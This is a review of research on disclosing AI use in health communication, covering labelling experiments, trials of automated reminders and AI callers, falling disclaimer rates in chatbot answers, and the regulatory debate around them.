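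Software that handles paperwork probably doesn't make a doctor less caring, and it could leave more time for patients. Participants may have taken the statement as a sign that the doctor likes to save effort. Any mention of office software might also seem odd in an advertisement, and the study had no comparison with, say, a doctor who advertised an online booking system. Still, *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes similar results from outside medicine. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing AI use reduced trust in people and organisations, because using AI seemed less legitimate.

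### Eye movements and heartbeats

Ratings depend on what people are willing to report, so Sun and colleagues also measured bodily responses. They took answers to common health questions from professionals and from GPT-4, and then labelled each answer as human or AI regardless of who had written it. An online survey had 142 participants, and a laboratory study had 40. Trust averaged as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5:

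| Real author and label | Online survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, human label | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Human text, AI label | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| AI text, human label | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| AI text, AI label | 3.87 | 3.78 |

As in the Duke survey, people preferred the AI's text but disliked the AI label. Neither effect was consistently stronger. With accurate labels, people favoured the professionals' advice in the online survey but the AI's in the laboratory. Most participants in both were under 35.

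In the laboratory, eye tracking showed that participants' eyes stopped more often on the text of an answer labelled as AI's. They may have been reading it more critically, as one survey participant described doing on seeing an AI label.

The other measurements are harder to interpret. Heart-rate variability was higher with the AI label, which usually indicates calm, but skin temperature was also higher, which Sun and colleagues took as a possible sign of stress. They didn't correct these tests for the number of comparisons, so chance could explain either result. None of the physiological measures correlated with trust.

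Using eye movements alone, a computer model predicted whether people rated their trust as high or low with 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. This doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

Many more people ask AI about their health now than when Reis and colleagues ran their experiments, so the penalty might have faded. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of those experiments. The newer studies, by Landrum and colleagues and by Schaffernak and colleagues, came out in 2026 but use data from 2025.

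Reis and colleagues asked British people how willing they were to follow a doctor's advice, whereas the nurse experiment asked Americans whether somebody else should take a nurse's. The difference between their *d* values, at least 0.31 and about 0.2, therefore doesn't show that the penalty has fallen by a third. Even an exact repeat with 410 people per label couldn't settle whether it had, because the change in *d* would have a margin of error of about 0.19 either way. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.31 to 0.2 would take about 2,600 people per label in both the original and the repeat.

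Comparing heavy and light users of AI within one study gives a rough idea of whether experience narrows the gap between ratings of human and AI sources. Landrum and colleagues found that people with more experience of generative AI rated every source higher, including the human nurse, so experience didn't clearly narrow the gap. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* reports a single-centre survey in which patients had much more confidence in doctors than in these models, even though most used the models regularly.

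These comparisons don't suggest that familiarity alone will remove the penalty. But they don't rule out a general shift in attitudes among heavy and light users alike, and regular users in 2025 may differ from people who start using AI in 2027.

### Whether lower ratings mean that patients come to harm

These results don't establish that AI advice should go unlabelled. Some readers will argue that disclosure harms patients if a label makes them less willing to follow good advice, but several steps in that argument are weak.

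The experiments compare the AI label with a human label, which a clinic couldn't honestly put on a chatbot's reply. The realistic alternative to disclosure is no label, which neither Reis and colleagues nor Landrum and colleagues tested. In the Duke survey, the AI label's negative effect was about a third smaller when compared with no label than with a human label. Unlabelled replies also do well partly because readers can be mistaken about who wrote them. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) found little evidence that people can tell AI-written health advice from human-written advice.

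The penalty also depends on readers noticing the label and not already knowing that the advice comes from AI. Reis and colleagues excluded 9% of the people they recruited for their second experiment because they couldn't correctly identify the source afterwards, and Landrum and colleagues removed people who failed a similar check. A busy patient might never notice the label. Someone who has chosen to open a chatbot learns nothing from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a basic AI notice made no detectable difference to how people saw a chatbot.

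Participants in the experiment by Reis and colleagues were also judging advice to other people, on matters such as reflux and whether to have a colonoscopy. The effect could be smaller in real life, because a person in pain cares more about relief than about who wrote the advice. It could also be larger, since people may worry more about uniqueness neglect when the case is their own.

Even research on "adherence" to AI advice often does not measure whether people who are willing to follow the advice actually do. For example, in *Can users trust AI doctors?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 224 people in China whether they intended to follow such advice, but did not observe whether they did.

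We can roughly estimate how much the AI label would change what patients do. If the label lowers real patients' intention to follow advice by 0.31 standard deviations, and intention and behaviour correlate at 0.42, as the meta-analysis of health behaviour implies, then behaviour would fall by 0.31 × 0.42, or 0.13 standard deviations. This assumes that the correlation is entirely causal and that the label affects behaviour only through intention. If half of patients would otherwise follow the advice, about 45 in 100 would follow it instead of 50. That difference would matter across a large health system, but the estimate is a guess that depends on several assumptions.

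Finally, the advice may have deserved the trust it lost. A physician had checked every reply that Reis and colleagues used, and Landrum and colleagues used only accurate advice. Participants who doubted the advice were therefore doubting good advice, and a label could not have protected anyone from a mistake.

Evidence is limited and mixed on whether people become more discerning when advice seems to come from AI. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants distinguished most clearly between styles of advice when it was labelled as AI's. When it was labelled as an expert's, they mostly noticed differences in readability. This is consistent with the extra attention to the text that Sun and colleagues recorded, although people who notice differences in style may not notice errors.

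In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims, laid out as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false claim was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. People found the true claims about equally credible in every format. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the credibility of the false claims at 2.17 on average in an article and 2.56 in a ChatGPT conversation. People who often used AI were no better protected against the false claims.

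These readers believed bad advice attributed to ChatGPT too readily, but the attribution did not make them reject good advice. The layout changed along with the apparent source, and false claims seemed even more credible when presented as forum posts, so the conversational format may matter more than the attribution to AI. The study also did not test advice attributed to a doctor.

None of these labelling experiments tested whether an AI label lowers people's willingness to follow advice mainly when the advice is wrong. An experiment could test this by giving people both right and wrong advice under a human label, an AI label and no label.

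## What people did when an automated caller or texter identified itself

In the labelling experiments, people said they were slightly less willing to follow advice that seemed to come from AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) counted actual purchases in *Machines vs. Humans*, which studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Each customer got a highly structured call offering to renew a loan.

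*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), an announcement from the study's publisher, INFORMS, describes an experiment that randomly assigned customers to calls from a proficient employee, an inexperienced one or a voice chatbot. In some calls the chatbot never disclosed that it was a machine. In others it did so at the beginning, after the conversation, or only once the customer had bought something.

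The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as the proficient employees and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Together, these figures imply that a chatbot that identified itself at the start sold roughly 0.8 times as much as the inexperienced employees. According to *Machines vs. Humans*, customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Their calls were much shorter, but hang-ups alone didn't explain the lost sales.

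Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before. A clinic can't make much use of the finding about timing where European or Californian law requires the notice at the start of the call. A notice that comes after the decision also protects sales by withholding information that customers could have used to decide.

### Why a loan offer is a poor guide to a refill reminder

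People lose nothing by refusing a loan they didn't ask for, and refusing may be wise. The caller gains from a yes, so customers have good reason to look for grounds to say no. A refill reminder is about a medicine that the patient and a doctor have already agreed on, and the patient is the one who loses by ignoring it. The reminder can also work on patients who don't trust the sender at all, because someone who has forgotten a prescription only needs to remember it. A sales pitch also takes several minutes of attention, whereas patients have usually read a short text before deciding what to think of the sender.

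A second field experiment suggests that the penalty for disclosure depends on what the caller wants. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, and randomised 11,000 drivers who were due a call from its voice chatbot. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by around 11%, a small fraction of the fall in loan sales. The drivers were being offered work, which is presumably why they use the platform. The two experiments also differed in date, script and outcome, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

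*Machines vs. Humans* suggests late disclosure as a remedy, while *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* tests making the chatbot sound more human with interjections and filler words. These raised the response probability by over 5.6% and the share of drivers who meant to accept an order by over 10.1%, and they still helped when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a chatbot. A clinic should be wary of copying this, because filler words serve only to make a machine sound like a person, and a confused patient may remember them better than the disclosure.

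Some health messages are more like the loan offer than the refill text. For example, a call offering a cancer test to someone who hasn't considered one has to persuade them, and they can hang up at any time.

### What automated reminders achieve

Trials show that automated reminders from clinics can change what people do, though usually not by much. In *The Impact of Text Message Reminders on Adherence to Antimalarial Treatment*, a 2014 trial in northern Ghana, 66.4% of people sent a short reminder reported finishing their malaria tablets, compared with 61.5% of those sent nothing. A second version of the message made no significant difference. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial of 1,424 heart patients in which personalised texts had no effect on medication adherence after 12 months.

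Reminders seem to work best on people who already mean to act. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* (2026) contrasts two trials in Catalonia's bowel-cancer screening programme. In one, the programme texted people who had requested a test kit but not returned it within 14 days, and 64.2% completed the test, compared with 53.7% under usual care. The other trial replaced invitation letters with texts to everyone who hadn't responded, but participation didn't improve and the researchers stopped the trial early.

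The largest of the medication trials here is Nudge, which Ho, Glorioso and colleagues, in *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, reported in *JAMA* in January 2025. It enrolled 9,501 patients at three health systems in Colorado who were at least a week late in refilling a heart, blood-pressure, cholesterol or diabetes medicine. One group got usual care with no texts. The others got a plain reminder, a reminder with a behavioural "nudge" (for example, an appeal to what other people do), or the nudge plus a chatbot that asked what was stopping them. Pharmacy records showed the share of days on which each patient had medicine available:

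| Group | First 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 56.2% | 60.6% |
| Plain reminder | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Nudge | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| Nudge plus chatbot | 61.6% | 63.0% |

People who got the texts refilled sooner, with a median first gap of 9 or 10 days, compared with 15 for those who got none. After a year the difference had shrunk to about 2 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant after Ho and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They chose the three-month analysis only after the trial, so it deserves some caution. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths didn't differ.

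These patients had good reason to think the messages were automated. The health systems mailed them a letter about the study beforehand, the messaging system accepted set replies such as "done" and "stop", and people with only a landline got a recorded call (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*). The protocol called the chatbot AI, but the chatbot followed a script, so Ho and colleagues' term, "fixed-message chatbot", is more accurate.

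Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence*, found that the 47% of texted patients who replied had medicine available on 71% of days, compared with 55.9% for those who never replied. The more likely explanation is that people who read and answer messages also collect their prescriptions, not that the conversation itself helped. Even patients whose reply was "stop", which ended the texts, had medicine available on 9.6 percentage points more days than those who never replied, after adjustment for patient characteristics.

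### Chatbots and AI callers

In September 2022 Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024), in *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, randomised 249,705 adults in Chaco province who were due another dose of COVID-19 vaccine. A third got no message, a third got one WhatsApp reminder, and a third got a WhatsApp chatbot that found the nearest vaccination centre, asked them to pick a day and reminded them the evening before. Health ministry records show that 0.70% of those who got no message had the vaccine within four weeks. The reminder added 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot 1.56, at a cost of about $46 for each extra vaccination. Users answered the chatbot by choosing from menus, which made it easy to tell that it was automated.

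Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, tested a chatbot built on a large language model. They randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui, with 2,671 parents of girls. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of those who got usual care. Most had only booked; 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with one in the other group. Parents knew they were in a study, and those in the chatbot group knew they could question a chatbot, so the results did not depend on hiding that it was a machine.

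Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate didn't change significantly, even though bookings roughly quadrupled. Researchers who had measured only willingness would have concluded that the chatbot failed. The labelling experiments could mislead in the same way, though it's unclear in which direction.

Evidence on AI telephone calls is thinner. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* (Bhimani, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a week in which an AI agent called Ana phoned 1,878 patients of WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, to offer a home test for bowel cancer. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2% accepted a kit, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. Part of the gap arose because Ana reached a larger share of the Spanish speakers. Among patients it reached, the rates work out at about 26% for Spanish speakers and 13% for English speakers.

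The study had no comparison group that got a call from a person or no call at all, so it can't show what Ana added. It also has no data on how many people used the kits, and several of its authors work for the company that makes Ana. Bhimani and colleagues don't report how Ana introduced itself, which matters because people could easily mistake a caller with a woman's name and a natural voice for a member of staff.

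Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had AI agents call 2,000 older adults with high blood pressure to collect a reading. Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* reports that the agents reached 85% of them, and that 60% of those reached, or about half of everyone on the list, gave a reading during the call that met the required standard. The study had no control group. Medical Dialogues' *AI helped older adults report accurate blood pressure readings at home* explains that the health system couldn't have made enough calls with human staff alone, so many of these patients would probably not have been called otherwise.

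*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI calls to follow up people with an irregular heartbeat after a hospital stay. The trial's main aim was to find out whether such calls are feasible, and a problem with the supplier partly answered that. Another organisation bought the firm that supplied the technology, so the researchers stopped recruiting early. *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management* reports that only 20 of the 82 patients assigned to the calls had finished the programme by then, and the rest got the remaining content as a survey.

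### The comparison that is missing

Openly automated messages can therefore get people to refill prescriptions and book vaccinations, but this doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. The texts in Nudge might have worked better, or just as well, if patients had thought a nurse was typing them. Finding out would require a trial that sends everyone the same message and randomly assigns who also gets the identity disclosure.

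As of early December 2026, no health trial seems to have had an automated caller or texter identify itself and recorded what patients then did. The closest experiment, *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, varied whether people learned that AI had made a video about care after dental surgery. But the participants imagined having the surgery, and the researchers measured whether they intended to follow the instructions.

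Other studies compare automated systems with humans but don't isolate the effect of disclosure. *Participants, Usage, and Use Patterns of a Web-Based Intervention* describes a trial that assigned people at risk of depression to human or automated support, but those with human support could also ask their counsellor questions, so the groups differed in more than how the support was labelled. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at collecting debts. That could be because borrowers recognised the AI or because it was worse at the job.

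*Can Automated Text Messaging Successfully Monitor Antibiotic Adherence* describes a programme for adolescents and young women with pelvic infections. Software sent every text, but the researchers signed them "TECH-N Nurses" to foster a sense of connection. A patient who texted back about a worrying symptom therefore had good reason to think she was writing to a nurse. The signature may have helped, but the trial had no comparison group that received texts with an honest signature.

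A disclosure can change behaviour only if people don't already know they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment outside health, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Patients who get a clipped text with a menu of numbered replies probably also know that it is automated. Any effect of disclosure should be largest when the message is a warm, well-composed paragraph from "your care team", since the Duke survey suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise.

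### A trial that would answer the question

A health system could run the missing trial on patients who are a week late with a refill. Half would get this text:

> Riverside Clinic: your blood-pressure tablets are due for a refill. Reply YES to order them.

The other half would get the same text with a disclosure in front:

> AI wrote this message for Riverside Clinic: your blood-pressure tablets are due for a refill. Reply YES to order them.

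A language model should write the reminders so that the disclosure is true. A nurse should check them to protect patients and, in California, to let the clinic lawfully leave the disclosure off the first version. Neither version should carry a nurse's name. The outcome would be whether the pharmacy's records show a refill within 30 days, measured for everyone assigned a message, including those who never opened it.

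Suppose that 60% refill without the disclosure and 57% with it. The number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refill rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Filling in the numbers gives

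*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,230

That makes about 8,460 patients in all. For a 90% chance of detection, 1.282 replaces 0.842 and the total rises to about 11,300.

Sixty per cent is a reasonable guess for the first group, because half of the texted patients in Nudge had refilled within about 10 days and three-quarters within about two months. A three-point difference is also worth detecting, because the texts in Nudge raised the share of days with medicine by only about five points in the first three months. A three-point loss from disclosure would cancel more than half of a benefit that size.

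Nudge would have had enough patients for the smaller version if it had split them into two groups instead of four. Vaccination researchers have enrolled far more. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* covers three trials that randomly assigned 386,615 patients to one of 14 messages or to none. With that many patients, researchers could test for a drop of one percentage point, from 60% to 59%, which requires about 37,800 patients per group.

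Finding no difference would also be useful. With 4,230 patients per group, the margin of error is about 2.1 points either way, so equal refill rates would rule out a three-point loss. They wouldn't show that patients had read the disclosure and been unaffected by it. If a third of patients never looked at the text, a three-point drop overall would mean a 4.5-point drop among those who did.

The researchers could later ask a sample of patients who they thought had written the message. They shouldn't ask only whether patients remembered a notice, because in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one.

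Getting consent is difficult because a letter explaining that the trial is about AI labels would tell both groups that an AI is involved, when only one group is meant to know. An ethics board can waive individual consent for research with minimal risk, as one did for the flu-vaccine texts in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*. The Nudge study also had a waiver, but its researchers still wrote to patients and let them opt out. A letter saying that the clinic is comparing different wordings would be honest without revealing the AI. Patients could then stay in the same group for a year to show whether any effect of the label fades as they get used to it.

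A refill trial wouldn't settle the question for AI callers that offer something new, such as a cancer test. That would take a separate trial, and its size depends heavily on which earlier experiment is the better guide. Assuming that 7.1% of patients would accept a kit without disclosure, the rate at which English speakers accepted one from Ana, the trial would need about 200 patients per group to detect an 80% drop like the one for the loans. It would need about 16,000 per group to detect an 11% drop like the one for the truck drivers.

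## How chatbots stopped saying they are not doctors

Early chatbots often answered health questions with a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", but newer ones rarely do. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from a model released in 2022 and in 0.97% of answers from models released in 2025. For questions about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

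### How the researchers counted

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Between February and April 2025, they gave each model every question and image three times.

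The years therefore refer to when a model came out. The study compares old and new models as they behaved in early 2025, and the number of models behind each figure varies a good deal:

| Models released in | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer | Models behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | Three models, from 6% to 16.5% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Mostly low rates, but 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash |
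| 2025 | 0.97% | Four models, from 0% to 2.1% |

The decline in disclaimers is clear enough, but the 2024 average it is measured from apparently came mostly from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The 1.05% figure for images in 2025 is harder to accept because it doesn't fit the study's own details. Three of the four models included almost no disclaimers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin. A simple average across the four models is about 10%. On that calculation, disclaimers on images fell by about half rather than almost disappearing.

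The researchers looked for disclaimers by searching for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and by reviewing answers by hand. They therefore counted identity disclosures, such as "I am an AI", together with medical disclaimers. The missed-tablet text from the clinic's assistant would presumably have counted because it contains the words "I'm only an AI", even without its last sentence.

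The researchers deliberately didn't count advice to consult a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's limits. "If this tablet is a blood thinner, ring the pharmacist before taking it late" would not have counted as a disclaimer. This method is reasonable, but it means that an answer "without a disclaimer" could still have included advice to go straight to hospital.

Sharma and colleagues also didn't see any notices that an app might show around the conversation, because they accessed the models through the interfaces that software developers use.

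### Dropping a disclaimer and dropping a referral

A later audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), counted disclaimers and referrals separately. It asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases, most of them describing a condition such as depression or insomnia. Each case had three versions, written as if from a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer.

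The models were more cautious with patients and relatives than with clinicians. They more often recommended a professional (95% of answers versus 66%) and more often included a disclaimer (14% versus 6%). Part of this gap may have come from how the questions were worded, because the clinicians' versions always named the condition, while most of the others only described symptoms.

Twenty-one models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 91%. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by developer or generation. These are some of the rates when the person asking was the patient:

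| Model | Recommended a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 100% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 62% | 1% |

OpenAI's newer model dropped the disclaimer entirely but recommended seeing a professional every time. The decline can also be reversed. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers from Grok 3, but later Grok models often included one.

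The 85% figure for answers that recommend seeing a professional may be somewhat too high. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classified the answers, and people who checked a sample found such a recommendation in only 74% of it. They often disagreed about what counted, which is understandable when an answer mentions in passing that "a therapist can help", but they agreed much more about disclaimers. The audit also covers only mental health.

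Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, covers a wider range of complaints, from toothache to emergencies. The study took 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors, and a physician and a psychologist graded how urgent each one was. Four models answered all of them in July 2025. The researchers then gave each of the 908 answers one of five grades:

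1. No disclaimer or referral
2. A general disclaimer only
3. Advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. Advice to see a doctor
5. Advice to see a doctor urgently

All four models gave stronger referrals as the questions became more urgent. Some kind of referral appeared in 97% of answers, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Each answer received only the highest grade it qualified for, so the study can't show how many referrals came with a disclaimer.

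Grok 3 was one of the four models, and 89% of its answers included advice to see a doctor, either urgently or routinely. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the same model gave no disclaimers. The two studies used different questions, but it seems safe to conclude that a model can drop the disclaimer that it is unqualified and still advise people to see a doctor.

Leaving out a referral is usually worse for patients than leaving out a disclaimer. Someone with crushing chest pain probably already knows that a chatbot is not a doctor, but they may stay at home if the answer doesn't tell them to call an ambulance immediately. In Reis's study, only 4 of the 160 answers to highly urgent questions failed to tell the patient outright to see a doctor.

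Advice to see a doctor can become boilerplate too. Raters judged that about a third of the questions described problems that patients could treat themselves or leave for a while, but three of the four models mostly gave those patients this advice also. People who get the same advice for a mild rash and a suspicious mole may start to ignore it, and those who always follow it will make many unnecessary appointments.

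Advice to see a doctor also has to get the timing right. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but, in more complicated cases, often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could safely wait. OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people really use ChatGPT. An audit that only checks whether an answer mentions a doctor would count "see your GP next week" as a success even if the patient needed surgery that night.

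### What a disclaimer does for the company

A disclaimer may protect the company more than the patient, so it is surprising that companies let so many disappear. One explanation is that companies still have disclaimers in their terms of use. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the terms for both ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that the products aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Few patients will read those terms before asking a health question, but a company can still rely on them in a dispute.

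The product descriptions make a similar distinction. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a service "designed to support, not replace, medical care". TribLive reports that both companies tell people not to use their chatbots to diagnose conditions, and suggest using them to explain test results, prepare for appointments or find trends in medical records. But when a patient uploads a blood test and asks what it means, a useful explanation may well come close to a diagnosis.

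The wording matters because, in the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence that the product is safe and effective, so makers write "not intended for diagnosis" partly to stay outside medical device rules.

Whether it succeeds is disputed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by two Harvard students, points out that the FDA doesn't have to accept a company's own description of its product and can also consider the product's design and what the company knows about how people use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the students argue that by failing to prevent this use, the company has in effect intended it.

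The first part of that argument is stronger than the second. A disclaimer can't settle what a product is intended for if everything else about it suggests it is meant for diagnosis. But failing to block a use isn't quite the same as intending it, and by that reasoning an ordinary search engine might be a medical device too. The article proposes what the FDA should do, and the FDA hasn't adopted its view.

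The FDA has mostly been loosening its approach. In January 2026 it revised two guidance documents, according to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*. One concerns low-risk wellness products, which the FDA will generally leave alone, although CDO Magazine notes that products marketed as "medical" or "clinical grade" remain regulated. The other relaxes enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that this change applies to recommendations made to healthcare providers, so it doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

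On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's main idea as assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A disclaimer changes neither, so if the FDA adopts that approach, "this is not medical advice" should count for less than it does when regulators focus on intended use.

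No rule has resulted yet. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, some came from healthcare provider groups, which want device makers to be responsible for the safety of their devices. Companies that have told users not to rely on their answers presumably won't want that responsibility.

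Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a product's "intended purpose" depends largely on what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in its advertising and in its clinical evaluation. A company's own words may therefore matter more than in the United States. But a firm that advertises an app as able to "spot skin cancer early" will have trouble relying on a "for information only" notice in the app.

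None of these device rules requires a general chatbot to include a disclaimer in its answers, and neither does Article 50 or AB 3030. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that Sharma and colleagues also point out that no consistent, enforceable regulation requires one across countries.

### The warning at the bottom of Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, so some people get AI health advice without opening a chatbot. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that experts considered several of these summaries misleading. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of the usual advice and could increase their risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm,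 investigation reveals* (2026).

Search Engine Journal reports that Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. Google later told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information "was not inaccurate". It nevertheless removed the summaries for some medical searches, including ones about the normal range for liver blood tests, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026).

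A second *Guardian* story, in February, was about the warnings. The Irish Examiner reprinted it as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. It reports that people saw no disclaimer when the medical advice first appeared. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end to find a notice in a smaller, lighter font. The notice described the summary as information only, advised seeing a professional for a diagnosis or medical advice, and warned that the AI might make mistakes.

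Google didn't deny that the notice appeared there, but said it was inaccurate to suggest that the summaries don't encourage people to seek professional advice. It said the summaries themselves often mention medical attention "when appropriate".

The critics wanted a prominent disclaimer, but Google answered that it gave referrals. That would be a good answer if the referrals appeared where people needed them, but the company gave no figures on how often they did. For the patient with pancreatic cancer, "ask your dietitian before cutting down on fat", right beside the advice, would have been much more useful than a general warning, however prominent. However, a system that gets the advice wrong may also fail to recognise that a referral is needed. A fixed notice at the top has the advantage of not depending on the AI's judgement.

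The notice may not protect Google much either. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a Munich court granted a publishing house an interim injunction on 28 May 2026, after an AI Overview wrongly linked it to subscription scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court also found that telling users to check the information did not shield Google from liability. Google still maintained that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder (2026).

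The case concerned a company's reputation, not a patient's health. Someone suing over bad medical advice would face further obstacles, such as proving that the advice had made them ill. But if other courts take the same view, companies will have less legal reason to include disclaimers and more reason to get the answers right.

### A lost safeguard or less boilerplate

Sharma and colleagues see the decline as the loss of a safeguard. A fluent answer can look like something a clinician has approved, and even an accurate model sometimes makes mistakes. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. In November 2026, 115 British health charities and other organisations also asked for mandatory warnings about possible inaccuracies, along with directions to the NHS and other sources of help, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise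 concerns over AI-generated health information*.

Some suspect that companies removed the disclaimers for commercial reasons. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell (*AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*) that removing them could make people worry less about bad advice and use the products more. That is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine which changes to the models had caused the decline in disclaimers.

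Any protection the disclaimers gave was always uneven. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most cautious of OpenAI's models in the study, included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in 13.7% of those about emergencies and only 0.3% of those about medicines, such as whether two tablets were safe to take together. About three-fifths of all its disclaimers were in the mental health answers.

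The more favourable view is that developers removed boilerplate disclaimers as the answers improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models which interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This is consistent with that view but doesn't show that better accuracy led to fewer disclaimers, because newer models are more accurate and also differ in many other ways, including how companies train them to talk.

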